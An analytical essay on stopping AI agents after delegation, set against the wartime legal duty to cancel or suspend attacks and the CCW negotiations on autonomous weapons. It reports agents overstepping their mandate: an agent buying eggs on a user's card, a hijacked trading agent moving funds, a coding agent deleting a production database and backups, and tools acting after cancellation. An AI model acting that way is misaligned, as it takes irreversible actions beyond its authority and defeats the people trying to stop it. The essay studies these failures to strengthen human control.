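# Stopping AI agents after delegation, in light of the legal duty to abort attacks

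## Delegation, launch and the point of no return

Revocability is a person's ability to stop a task they have delegated, or to reverse its effects, after it has begun. This is hard with weapons that fly on or lie in wait after a soldier has activated them, and with AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools that affect the world, such as a web browser, a company database or a bank account. Militaries have worked on calling back weapons for decades, and the law obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Agents are newer, and the methods for calling them back are far less settled.

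The duty to abort attacks comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and binds states, armed groups and the people who fight for them. IHL does not govern an ordinary AI agent that books travel or pays invoices, and a company that builds such an agent without any means of recall does not breach it. The comparison between weapons and agents is therefore about design, specifically what must be in place before a person can recall something already in motion. It holds better for some tasks than for others.

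### Handing over a task

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent has direct access to code, files, browsers and outside services. As Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of the power to halt machines, an agent therefore takes actions that a chatbot would only describe. The model at the center of an agent still produces only text, such as a request to send an e-mail or run a command. A conventional program around the model, which engineers call a harness, holds the passwords, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. This loop runs until the task is finished or something interrupts it.

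According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, delegating a task to an AI agent involves transferring authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome, as well as the work itself. The transfer can repeat when an orchestrator, an agent that coordinates others, divides the task among sub-agents that the person never dealt with. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which considers agents that operate a person's online accounts, includes revocability in its definition of delegation. The account holder must be able to withdraw the authorization and end the agent's access. Without that ability, the arrangement begins to resemble a transfer of the account itself.

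A person who delegates a task to an agent chooses the goal and leaves the steps to the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 695 documented incidents, describes the interaction as an episode that begins when a person hands over authority and ends when the outcome comes back. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. The journalist had chosen to start the agent, but no person had chosen the purchase.

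Users seem to accept this trade more readily with practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any individual action about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so more than 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. These findings cover one company's product and mostly software work, so they may not apply to other fields such as finance. But if people do move from granting permission beforehand to intervening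 afterwards, it matters much more whether intervening works.

### Launch and commit point

Autonomous weapon systems put their users in a similar position. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, defines them as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Sensors compare the surroundings with a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with such a weapon begins at activation or only when something triggers it. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because people can make the legal assessments only before that moment.

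The launch of a weapon or an agent is the moment after which it proceeds without further human action. This moment is easy to identify for a missile, but for an agent it depends on the settings. If a person must approve every payment, each payment has its own launch. If the person has switched approvals off, the whole task has a single launch.

The commit point, which comes later, is the moment after which nobody can prevent an effect, such as the detonation of a warhead or the delivery of an e-mail. The computer-security paper *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls nearly the same idea the "commit boundary", the last point at which the system can still withhold an effect. Revocability can prevent an effect only between launch and the commit point.

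The commit point for a payment depends on how the money is sent. A Federal Reserve (2022) rule described the planned FedNow Service, which would settle payments between banks in real time, around the clock, every day of the year. According to Vixio's trade-press report *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers*, the Fed acknowledged that the irrevocability of instant payments can be a challenge for the industry. Other payment orders can sometimes be cancelled after a bank has accepted them. Under a section of Illinois commercial law, the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*, if the bank agrees to cancel such an order, the sender owes it for any resulting loss and expenses, including attorney's fees, whether or not the cancellation succeeds.

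Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million tool calls (a tool call is one use of one tool), and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Even a rate this small adds up over a long task. If such calls were scattered at random, a task of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. That figure is only an illustration, because the calls are surely not scattered at random. An agent that writes to customers will make many of them, while one that edits code will make very few.

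### Forty suppliers

In an invented case, a finance manager tells an agent to pay 40 suppliers from a list. The agent acts as orchestrator and gives ten suppliers to each of four sub-agents, which match invoices and issue the payments. Some payments go out as instant transfers, while others enter a queue at the company's payment service, which will release them at five o'clock. At two o'clock the manager learns by e-mail that the supplier list is fraudulent and the account numbers on it belong to thieves. By then 12 payments have settled and 18 are waiting in the queue. The sub-agents are still preparing the last ten, which will leave as instant transfers, one a minute.

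The manager naturally wants to "stop it", which could mean any of four separate acts that affect the 40 payments differently.

If the manager or an automatic check had rejected the list in the morning, all of them would have been saved, and there would have been no launch to revoke. At two o'clock, it is too late to refuse the task as a whole.

Halting an agent midway means breaking the loop in which it and its sub-agents are working. The ability to do this is called interruptibility, and it is the part of revocability that applies while an agent is acting. A halt in time would keep the last ten payments from being sent, but it would not by itself stop the 18 in the queue, because the payment service will release them whether or not any agent is still running. Perez points out that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that someone has to close each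 of them in turn. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker got into the dashboard of a trading agent and induced it to move funds, and nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had gone. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which tested the controls in common software for building agents, found that a tool could still take effect after the person cancelling had been told the run was over.

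Withdrawing authority removes an agent's permission to act but does not stop its process. If the manager revokes the agent's right to pay from the account, the agent may keep running but can no longer make payments. This could stop the 18 queued payments, but only if the payment service checks at five o'clock whether the permission is still valid. Many systems check earlier and do not check again. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent prepares a software deployment and the owner then revokes the only approval for it. The service's version check passes because the software has not changed, so the deployment goes ahead and counts as a success.

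For the remaining 12 payments, which have settled, the only remedy is to reverse the effects. *Stop Means Stop* observes that a human rejection is powerless once a system has captured a payment. The company has to take a new action, such as asking the receiving banks to return the money, and the thieves may have emptied the accounts.

Wang and colleagues divide a user's control into three capacities: bounding what an agent will do, stopping it while it acts, and reversing the action afterwards. Withdrawal of authority should be a fourth, because it can block an action that the agent has already launched but that has not yet taken effect. In the supplier case, nearly half the payments are at this stage.

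### The time budget

Whether a stop comes soon enough is a matter of arithmetic. The following budget is a framework made for this comparison and has no standing in law or engineering. A stop succeeds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to enforce < time left before the commit point.

Timing starts when the decisive information first becomes available to someone who could act on it. Noticing lasts until that person takes it in. Deciding includes any checking and any call to a superior. Transmitting lasts until the order reaches the machine, and enforcing lasts until the machine has stopped or turned away.

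In the missile example, a missile in flight sends pictures back to its operator, and a bus pulls up beside the target two and a half minutes before impact. The agent example covers the ten payments that the sub-agents are still preparing, and time is measured from when the e-mail arrives. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Missile | Agent, last ten payments |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |
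| Decide | 45 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Transmit | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Enforce | 10 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Total | 1 minute 20 seconds | 11 minutes 30 seconds |
| Time left | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 1 minute for the first payment, 10 for the last |

The operator diverts the missile with 70 seconds to spare. If the bus had arrived a minute before impact, the same crew working at the same speed would have been 20 seconds too late. The finance manager loses all ten payments. An instant off switch would not have saved any of them, because noticing and deciding alone took 11 minutes. An alert that cut the time to notice to two minutes would have saved four.

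The exact proportions depend on the invented numbers, so I would not rely on them, but real cases show the same shortage of time to intervene. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with every volume-level backup, in roughly nine seconds. That is too fast for any arrangement that waits for a person to notice and decide. In 60 of their 695 incidents, the failure was visible but left no meaningful chance to step in, and in 54 of those 60 the agent was working with high autonomy. The incidents come from public reports, so the counts do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

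The budget simplifies in at least two ways. It treats the four steps as a sequence, but a cautious manager could halt the agents first and investigate afterwards, which would remove most of the decision time from the total. It also treats enforcement as a single event. In practice, tools, automatic retries, open approval requests and helper agents may still be active when a stop is issued, according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), an engineering guide. Enforcement is therefore complete only when the last of these has ended.

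The right-hand side of the inequality can change too. Perez draws a parallel with railways, where physics sets the time a train needs to brake and no rule can shorten it. Regulators can still limit the train's speed or require more distance between trains, so that it can stop in time. Holding the 18 queued payments until five o'clock similarly leaves more time to stop them. They have three hours left when the e-mail arrives, and a manager who needs eleven and a half minutes has ample time, provided the order reaches the queue as well as the agents.

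## The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack

IHL requires an attacker who learns in time that a strike would be unlawful to stop it. The rule is in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. Most of the precautions that Article 57 requires to protect civilians apply before launch. The attacker must verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians, and give a warning if circumstances permit. Paragraph 2(b) also applies after launch. It says that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

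Under the Protocol, any violent act against an enemy counts as an attack, even a purely defensive one. A warship that fires at an incoming aircraft is therefore carrying out an attack, and the duty to cancel or suspend applies.

### Whom the duty binds

Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel an attack, whereas the preceding paragraph applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the duty to cancel applies primarily to the people who carry out the attack, but also to planners and commanders. The commentary gives the example of an airman ordered to machine-gun troops on a road who finds only children walking to school. The airman must hold fire, even though the order still stands.

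Some states worried about how far down the ranks the duty reaches. Switzerland ratified the Protocol with a reservation that confined the duties in Article 57(2) to commanders at battalion level and above, and withdrew it in 2005. The United Kingdom declared in 1998 that the duty to cancel extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. This is sensible for a soldier who loads shells and has no say over where they land, but it creates a difficulty when knowledge and authority sit with different people. An analyst watching a video feed may see the bus first, while only a commander in another building can call off the strike. The duty then has little effect unless the analyst can reach the commander quickly, and the call itself uses up part of the time budget.

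### What has to become apparent

The words "becomes apparent" set a threshold of knowledge that requires more than a bare possibility that something has gone wrong, but less than certainty. Under the general standard for precautions, as the ICRC states it, commanders and others responsible must decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. They are not at fault for failing to act on facts that emerged only later.

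The rest of Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify targets. This weighs against reading the paragraph alone, which would let attackers avoid the duty to cancel by not watching, since nothing would then become apparent to them. The ICRC concludes that attackers must collect and analyze information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It also argues that instructions issued beforehand cannot be enough by themselves, because a duty to cancel would make no sense if all the necessary thinking could happen in advance.

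The duty arises if the target turns out not to be a military objective. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object can lose that status quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. If the soldiers get out and the owner drives home, an attacker who sees this must call off the strike.

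An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection, which goes beyond the safeguards for ordinary civilian property. Hospitals, ambulances, important cultural sites, dams and nuclear power stations all have it. This protection is not always absolute. A hospital can lose it if the enemy uses the building to commit harmful acts, but normally only after the attacker has given a warning and the enemy has ignored it. An attacker who discovers during a strike that the target is a hospital therefore has to establish more than whether soldiers are inside.

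Excessive harm to civilians is the trigger that requires the most judgment. IHL permits an attack that will probably kill some civilians if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, so the presence of civilians is not enough to trigger the duty. Either side of this comparison can change after launch. If a bus pulls up, the expected harm rises. If the target is a headquarters and its staff leave, the advantage falls, and a level of harm that was lawful ten minutes earlier may become excessive even though no more civilians are at risk. There is no common unit for comparing lives with military advantage, so two careful officers watching the same screen may disagree about whether the harm is excessive.

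The choice between cancelling and suspending an attack also matters in practice. If a train is crossing a targeted bridge, the attacker can suspend the attack until the train has passed and lose very little.

### Feasibility and the states outside the Protocol

Lawyers often describe a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. The word "feasible" comes from Rule 19 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law. It does not appear in Article 57(2)(b), although neighboring parts of the article use it. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law, and it generally binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

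| | Article 57(2)(b) | Rule 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Treaty | Customary law, as formulated by the ICRC |
| Conflicts covered | International | International and non-international |
| Strength | The attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" | Each party must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend |
| Triggers | Target not military, special protection, excessive civilian harm | Target not military, excessive civilian harm |

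Rule 19 omits special protection, which other rules in the same study cover. The two versions also differ over feasibility. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. In most cases the two versions lead to the same result, because no treaty can require the impossible, such as recalling a shell that has already been fired. The British declaration about "practical possibility" limits the duty in the same way.

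They could differ when stopping is possible but means giving up a military advantage. Suppose a pilot can steer a bomb into an empty field but will then lose the only chance that month to destroy a bridge. Since military considerations count towards feasibility, a lawyer might argue under Rule 19 that diverting the bomb was not feasible. But the proportionality test already counts the value of destroying the bridge as military advantage. If the harm is excessive even when the bridge is given its full value, counting the bridge again as a reason the pilot could not stop would defeat the rule. Feasibility is better understood as whether the attacker can stop, given the time, the equipment and the danger to the crew.

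The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and in 2006 two senior government lawyers objected to the ICRC study's method of identifying custom. The United States nevertheless accepts much of the substance, as its delegate made fairly clear on September 1, 2026 at a meeting of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records an American proposal for measures "to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", to the extent feasible and as necessary under the rules on attacks. The delegate added that such measures are sometimes not feasible. The American position thus differs from the ICRC's mainly over how often attackers will be able to call off unlawful attacks, rather than whether they should.

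Türkiye, which is also outside the Protocol, went further to protect its position. In a statement the United Nations recorded on September 4, its delegate said that obligations in the group's text applied to each state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations. Türkiye accepted the wording without conceding that it reflected settled custom. The treaty does not bind such a state, so the exact reach of Rule 19 has practical consequences for it.

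### The bridge at Grdelica

On April 12, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO regarded the bridge as part of a supply route for Serbian forces in Kosovo. A five-carriage passenger train came onto the bridge while a guided bomb was in flight, and the bomb hit the train. The crew then released a second bomb, which also hit the train. At least ten people died and at least 15 were injured. A committee reviewed the whole campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the committee's final report of June 2000 considers the strike in some detail.

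The day after the attack, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said the pilot had launched the bomb from many miles away and was watching the aim point on a screen when the train appeared. Clark said this was less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the prosecutor's office a technical study of the video NATO had released, argued that the video ran faster than real time and that the person guiding the bomb had considerably longer to react.

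The committee found that the dispute made little difference to its assessment of the first bomb. Even on Wenz's estimate, the person guiding it probably had less than seven or eight seconds to notice the train, grasp what it was, judge that hitting the bridge was no longer acceptable and steer the bomb somewhere safer. This person was also in a fast aircraft over hostile territory and had other tasks to perform. The committee considered the bridge a legitimate military objective, found that nobody had deliberately targeted the train, and saw no sufficient basis for investigating the first release.

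Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the second bomb. According to Clark, the pilot realized that the first bomb had hit the train and left the bridge standing, so he circled back and aimed at the end of the bridge opposite the one the train had come from. Smoke and cloud then covered the bridge, and the train had slid forward after the first impact. But before releasing the second bomb, the crew knew that a passenger train was on or very near the bridge, which Wenz put at about 50 meters long. The committee's members disagreed over whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate.

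Amnesty International argued in its own report that month that NATO should have stopped the attack once the train had been hit, unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely casualties. This is the right legal test whether the two bombs count as one attack or two. If they were a single attack, Article 57(2)(b) required the crew to suspend it once excessive harm became apparent. If the second release was a new attack, another part of Article 57 required them to refrain from launching it on the same ground. The published record contains no indication of why the attack on the bridge could not have been delayed by an hour.

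The committee's conclusion is a weak precedent for the duty to abort. The committee was advising on whether to open criminal investigations, and a state can fail to take a required precaution without any member of its forces committing a crime. Grdelica is more useful as an example of how the ability to abort can fail. A person guided the first bomb until impact but had almost no time to use that control. The crew had time to abort with the second bomb but decided to go ahead.

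### From a duty to abort to a duty to build

The duty to call off unlawful attacks does not by itself require attackers to use weapons they can recall. The duty is to do everything feasible to stop the attack, so it requires nothing when stopping is impossible. No one can recall a bullet or an ordinary artillery shell, for example, and states do not treat either as unlawful for that reason.

This leads to an awkward result, because the law would then require the least of attackers whose weapons are hardest to recall. The ICRC avoids this result by looking at an earlier decision, the choice of weapon. Article 57 separately requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, to minimize harm to civilians. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If an autonomous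 weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, and another available weapon, autonomous or not, would allow intervention, the rules may require the attacker to use the other one. By the same reasoning, an army with two autonomous weapons may have to use the one it can quickly deactivate.

The ICRC also holds that autonomous weapons need to be designed so that the user can monitor the situation and, where appropriate, intervene and deactivate them in time. Weapons that do not allow this must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, which destroys the weapon or makes it inoperable. They must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that the weapon stops functioning as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose.

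A fallback such as a self-destruct timer does not replace the ability to intervene. If a weapon patrols an area for 30 minutes and then destroys itself, the timer limits how long the weapon can do harm, but it will not protect a bus that arrives in the twelfth minute. The ICRC says that a self-deactivation mechanism or any other technical feature does not in itself fulfil the duty to take precautions. It therefore also wants limits on how long such weapons operate, over what area and against what targets, and would allow their use only where civilians are absent. A user who cannot recall the weapon has to make it very unlikely that a recall will be needed.

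The argument about choice of weapons is persuasive, but it has a gap that the ICRC's own proposal for a new treaty would help to fill. An attacker can choose only among available weapons. If an army never bought a recallable version, it cannot choose one on the day of the attack, and Article 57 does little to regulate procurement decisions made years earlier. Article 36 of the Protocol requires its parties to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances, but not whether a safer design was possible. Existing law therefore supports a duty to prefer weapons that people can stop, in some circumstances, but gives much weaker support for a general duty to build them.

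Bullets have never raised the issue because very little can change while one is in the air. A weapon that circles for hours leaves time for families to return, vehicles to change hands and soldiers to surrender. The ICRC observes that the risk of such changes increases with the size of the area, the duration of the operation and the pace of events. The case for requiring some means of recall grows with that risk and is strongest for long missions near civilians.

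### Judgment before launch, or during the attack

Several governments reject the idea that Article 57 requires human judgment during an attack. Israel's delegate told the Geneva meeting of September 1 that people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate objected to draft language requiring people to determine that a use would be lawful, saying that IHL requires the result to comply with the law but does not require a human determination. On this view, a commander who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for one hour may have made all the necessary legal judgments before launch.

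The ICRC agrees with some of this. Its delegate told the same meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They can control its effects partly through limits set in advance. The ICRC is also inconsistent, which does not help the case for intervention. As the previous section explained, it holds that an attack starts at activation and that people can make the legal assessments only before then. If every assessment were complete by then, it would be harder to see what a person should reassess later. The answer must be that the assessment at activation is a forecast, which can turn out to be wrong.

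In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) gives a different argument against the idea that the assessment can be completed at activation. Article 57(2)(a)(i) imposes a duty to verify targets, which Sari divides into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding how the law classifies the target, and picking out the particular person or object. With an autonomous weapon, the last element comes after launch, when the system selects what it will strike. Sari concludes that the operator cannot fully discharge the duty at activation, because the duty applies to the person or object actually selected.

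This also affects proportionality, because an attacker can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only after establishing that there is a military objective to attack. If verification is unfinished at activation, the weighing is unfinished too. Sari also cites a 2021 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that left open how long an assessment made before activation stays valid and whether anyone must keep it up to date.

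Sari's conclusion supports the ability to abort an attack, but not necessarily by a human. If legal duties continue after launch, something must be able to act on them, and that might be the weapon itself. Sari maps how the elements of verification divide between operators and machines, and considers what this implies for the ICRC's view that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Finland's delegate said more directly in Geneva that a weapon's onboard intelligence could abort an attack at any point of the authorized operation.

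A machine can carry out parts of this duty well. It can check whether a radar signature still matches the one it was built to attack, and break off if it doesn't. It is far less clear that it could recognize when an attack no longer offers a military advantage, or recognize a gesture of surrender that, in sensor data, resembles a man raising a rifle. In those cases an automatic abort can usefully add to human supervision but is a poor replacement for it. Nor does an automatic abort shift responsibility to the machine, since governments in the expert group have provisionally agreed that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines.

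Singapore objected on practical grounds to Ireland's proposal that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate gave the example of an autonomous air-defense system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when a person would probably not have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully in that time. Finland also wanted Ireland's phrase removed, because every weapon has a "point of no return" after which no one can abort the attack.

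Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy put into service in 1980 and that more than twenty other countries have adopted. As Sari describes, it searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at incoming threats without input from an operator during the engagement. If the crew had to approve each shot, the missile would often arrive before they could do so. Requiring that a person be able to stop every interception would rule out a class of weapons that navies have used for over 40 years, mostly against missiles and aircraft and with few civilians nearby.

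The objection is weaker for the rest of the operation. A defensive gun may need only seconds for an interception, but its crew may leave it on for hours. In that time an officer can see an airliner approaching on a civilian route and turn off the automatic mode before there is anything to intercept. The ICRC notes that operators supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time, and that defensive systems of this kind let them cancel or suspend an attack when necessary. The time budget may be far too short to recall one burst of fire but ample for the next. Which of these cases a legal rule should cover depends on what counts as the operation.

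Norway's reading of the Irish wording takes account of this. Its delegate told Singapore that nobody was asking for constant direct control, but that if the law requires a person to make a judgment at some point, that person must be able to apply it to the system at that point. Norway considered an assessment before activation sufficient in some cases but not all, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires reassessment as circumstances change.

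Pakistan, which is not a party to the Protocol, identified what still divided the two camps. The US had suggested that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including steps taken before use. Pakistan's delegate welcomed this, but asked what would follow if it meant only that personnel act with care and diligence. A diligent commander would then have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". The delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. Article 57 clearly requires care. States have not agreed on whether it also requires capacity, which is why the drafting of a single clause on deactivation attracted so much attention.

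### The deactivation clause in Geneva

The negotiations took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's mandate did not specify whether the instrument would be binding.

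Paragraph III.7 of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft dated December 18, lists measures by which states should ensure human judgment and control. Under item D, they should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. This resembles the ICRC's position but is weaker, because it uses "should" and because "and/or" lets states choose among the options. The ICRC wants human intervention first and automatic expiry only as a fallback, whereas a state could satisfy item D with a self-destruct timer and no means of recall. Item D was also provisional, since the participants had agreed that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did.

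The American approach was already visible in March. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary on that month's session, reports that US representatives again declined fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. According to the UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the chair circulated a draft final report on July 7 and a revised draft on September 3. By the debate on September 1, the deactivation clause had become item D of paragraph 38.

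In that debate the US delegate objected to the words "in a timely manner", arguing that IHL sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. The delegate proposed measures, to the extent feasible, to neutralize or deactivate a weapon when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. This wording, which drew on a CCW protocol on mines, would have limited the clause to leftover weapons, so it would not have covered a weapon still pursuing its mission as a bus approaches. The separate American paragraph on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement would have covered that case. Together, the two proposals were closer to the structure of Article 57 than the existing clause was, though both applied only to the extent feasible.

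China wanted developers to incorporate "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed. Its delegate mentioned small weapons that switch themselves off when they lose their connection. This put the obligation at the development stage, where the ICRC's argument from existing law is weakest, but "as needed" left each state to decide when it applied. Israel regarded the listed measures as practical tools that states might use in particular circumstances, and Australia said it could not support wording that required them in every case. Earlier that afternoon, the ICRC had called the measures a minimum that states should not dilute or present as optional. Item D covered only the ability of users to deactivate a weapon and did not oblige them to deactivate it on any given occasion.

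On September 3 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, went through the main changes in the revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons had been removed, one of the control measures had been split into two, and several smaller edits had been made. The chair did not mention any removal of the deactivation clause. Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis and warned against diluting it further.

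The negotiations continued through the following night and day. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the parties reached consensus during the night of Friday, September 4. The text was still not public two days later, according to the AFP report *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Citizen Digital, 2026). The chair presented the outcome to governments the next week (United Nations, transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The summary included "relevant measures" for exercising control and human judgment but did not name deactivation among them.

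These statements do not show whether the clause survived in the adopted report, and it may not have. Austria told the same session that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was enough to start negotiating a treaty. The report is not binding in any case. It recommended that the CCW's review conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue.

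Most governments arrived at that conference wanting a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that a proposed mandate to negotiate a binding treaty failed shortly before five in the morning on November 21, after the conference ran through its last night. The parties settled on a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

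News agencies described this differently. AFP wrote of a path towards an agreement, while the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), wrote that the effort to set rules had run aground. Either way, the practical effect for recallable weapons is the same for now. A deactivation clause can still become part of an instrument, but any one of the 128 parties can block it, and the instrument might be a political declaration. Until states agree on something else, an attacker's obligation to stop comes from Article 57 and Rule 19, and each state decides, subject to the existing law on weapons, how much ability to stop an attack it builds into its weapons.

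## How weapons are recalled or disarm themselves

Engineers have made weapons revocable in two ways. One is a link through which a person can order a weapon to turn away or hold its fire. The other is a mechanism that disarms the weapon after a set time or event, without an order.

### Recall on command

The US Navy's Tomahawk is a cruise missile, a small uncrewed jet that carries a warhead to a target. With early versions, the crew loaded the route before launch and could not change it afterwards. Block IV, which entered service in 2004, added a two-way satellite link that lets operators redirect the missile to another target, either stored on board or newly chosen, or make it circle while commanders decide. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometers an hour and can cover about 1,600 kilometers, so a long flight lasts nearly two hours, and the missile is still almost 150 kilometers from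 its target ten minutes before impact.

Besides a link to the weapon, the operator needs a current picture of the target, time to act on it, and a safe place to send the weapon. With a Tomahawk, the picture is the most likely of these to be missing. The missile can send back still images, but operators will usually have to learn from a drone, a satellite or someone nearby that a building has filled with civilians.

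Loitering munitions are small aircraft with built-in warheads that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. They can give their operators a much better view. The operator of an American Switchblade 300 watches video from its camera and can call off the attack during the dive, and the aircraft then climbs away and can attack again. It stays in the air for only about 10 to 20 minutes and cannot land for reuse, so an operator who calls off the attack must still crash it somewhere harmless. Some loitering munitions have no operator. Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy homes in on radar transmissions by itself, while a person guides the company's newer Harop by video and can pull it out of an attack.

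A laser-guided weapon steers towards a laser spot that someone holds on the target. If civilians appear, the crew moves the spot to empty ground, often chosen in advance. American forces call this "shift cold". The weapon still explodes, so this works only if there is empty ground within reach and enough flight time left for the weapon to turn. By NATO's account, the first bomb at Grdelica had less than a second of flight left.

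A close-in gun such as Phalanx is wired to its ship, so an enemy cannot use radio jamming to block the crew's order to hold fire. But a missile flying at 300 meters a second crosses the last two kilometers in under seven seconds, so the crew's main decision is when to leave the gun in automatic mode. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack in the Persian Gulf, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode. It fired at chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

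Nobody can recall or divert rounds that are already in the air. At sea, rounds that miss usually fall into the water. The land version of the gun, which the US Army has used to protect bases from rockets and mortars, fires shells that destroy themselves in the air if they miss, so that they do not land on nearby houses.

| | Later Tomahawks | Loitering munition with an operator | Close-in gun |
|---|---|---|---|
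| Link | Satellite radio | Usually direct radio | Ship's wiring |
| Picture | Mostly from other sources | Live video from the munition | Radar and the ship's crew |
| Time | Up to about two hours | Minutes to several hours | Seconds for each interception |
| Safe place | Another target, or empty land or sea | Back to circling, then open ground | None for rounds already fired |

### When the link is cut

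A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out the operator's signal at the weapon's receiver. The jammer often has an advantage because it is closer to the weapon than the operator is, and a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance it travels. If an operator 20 kilometers from a weapon and a jammer 2 kilometers from it transmit with equal power in all directions, the jammer's signal arrives (20 ÷ 2)² = 100 times as strong as the operator's.

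Engineers can offset much of this disadvantage by making the radio hop rapidly between frequencies or by giving the munition an antenna that is insensitive in the jammer's direction. But the munition usually gets closer to enemy jammers as it approaches its target, so the link is most likely to fail when the operator can best see a mistake.

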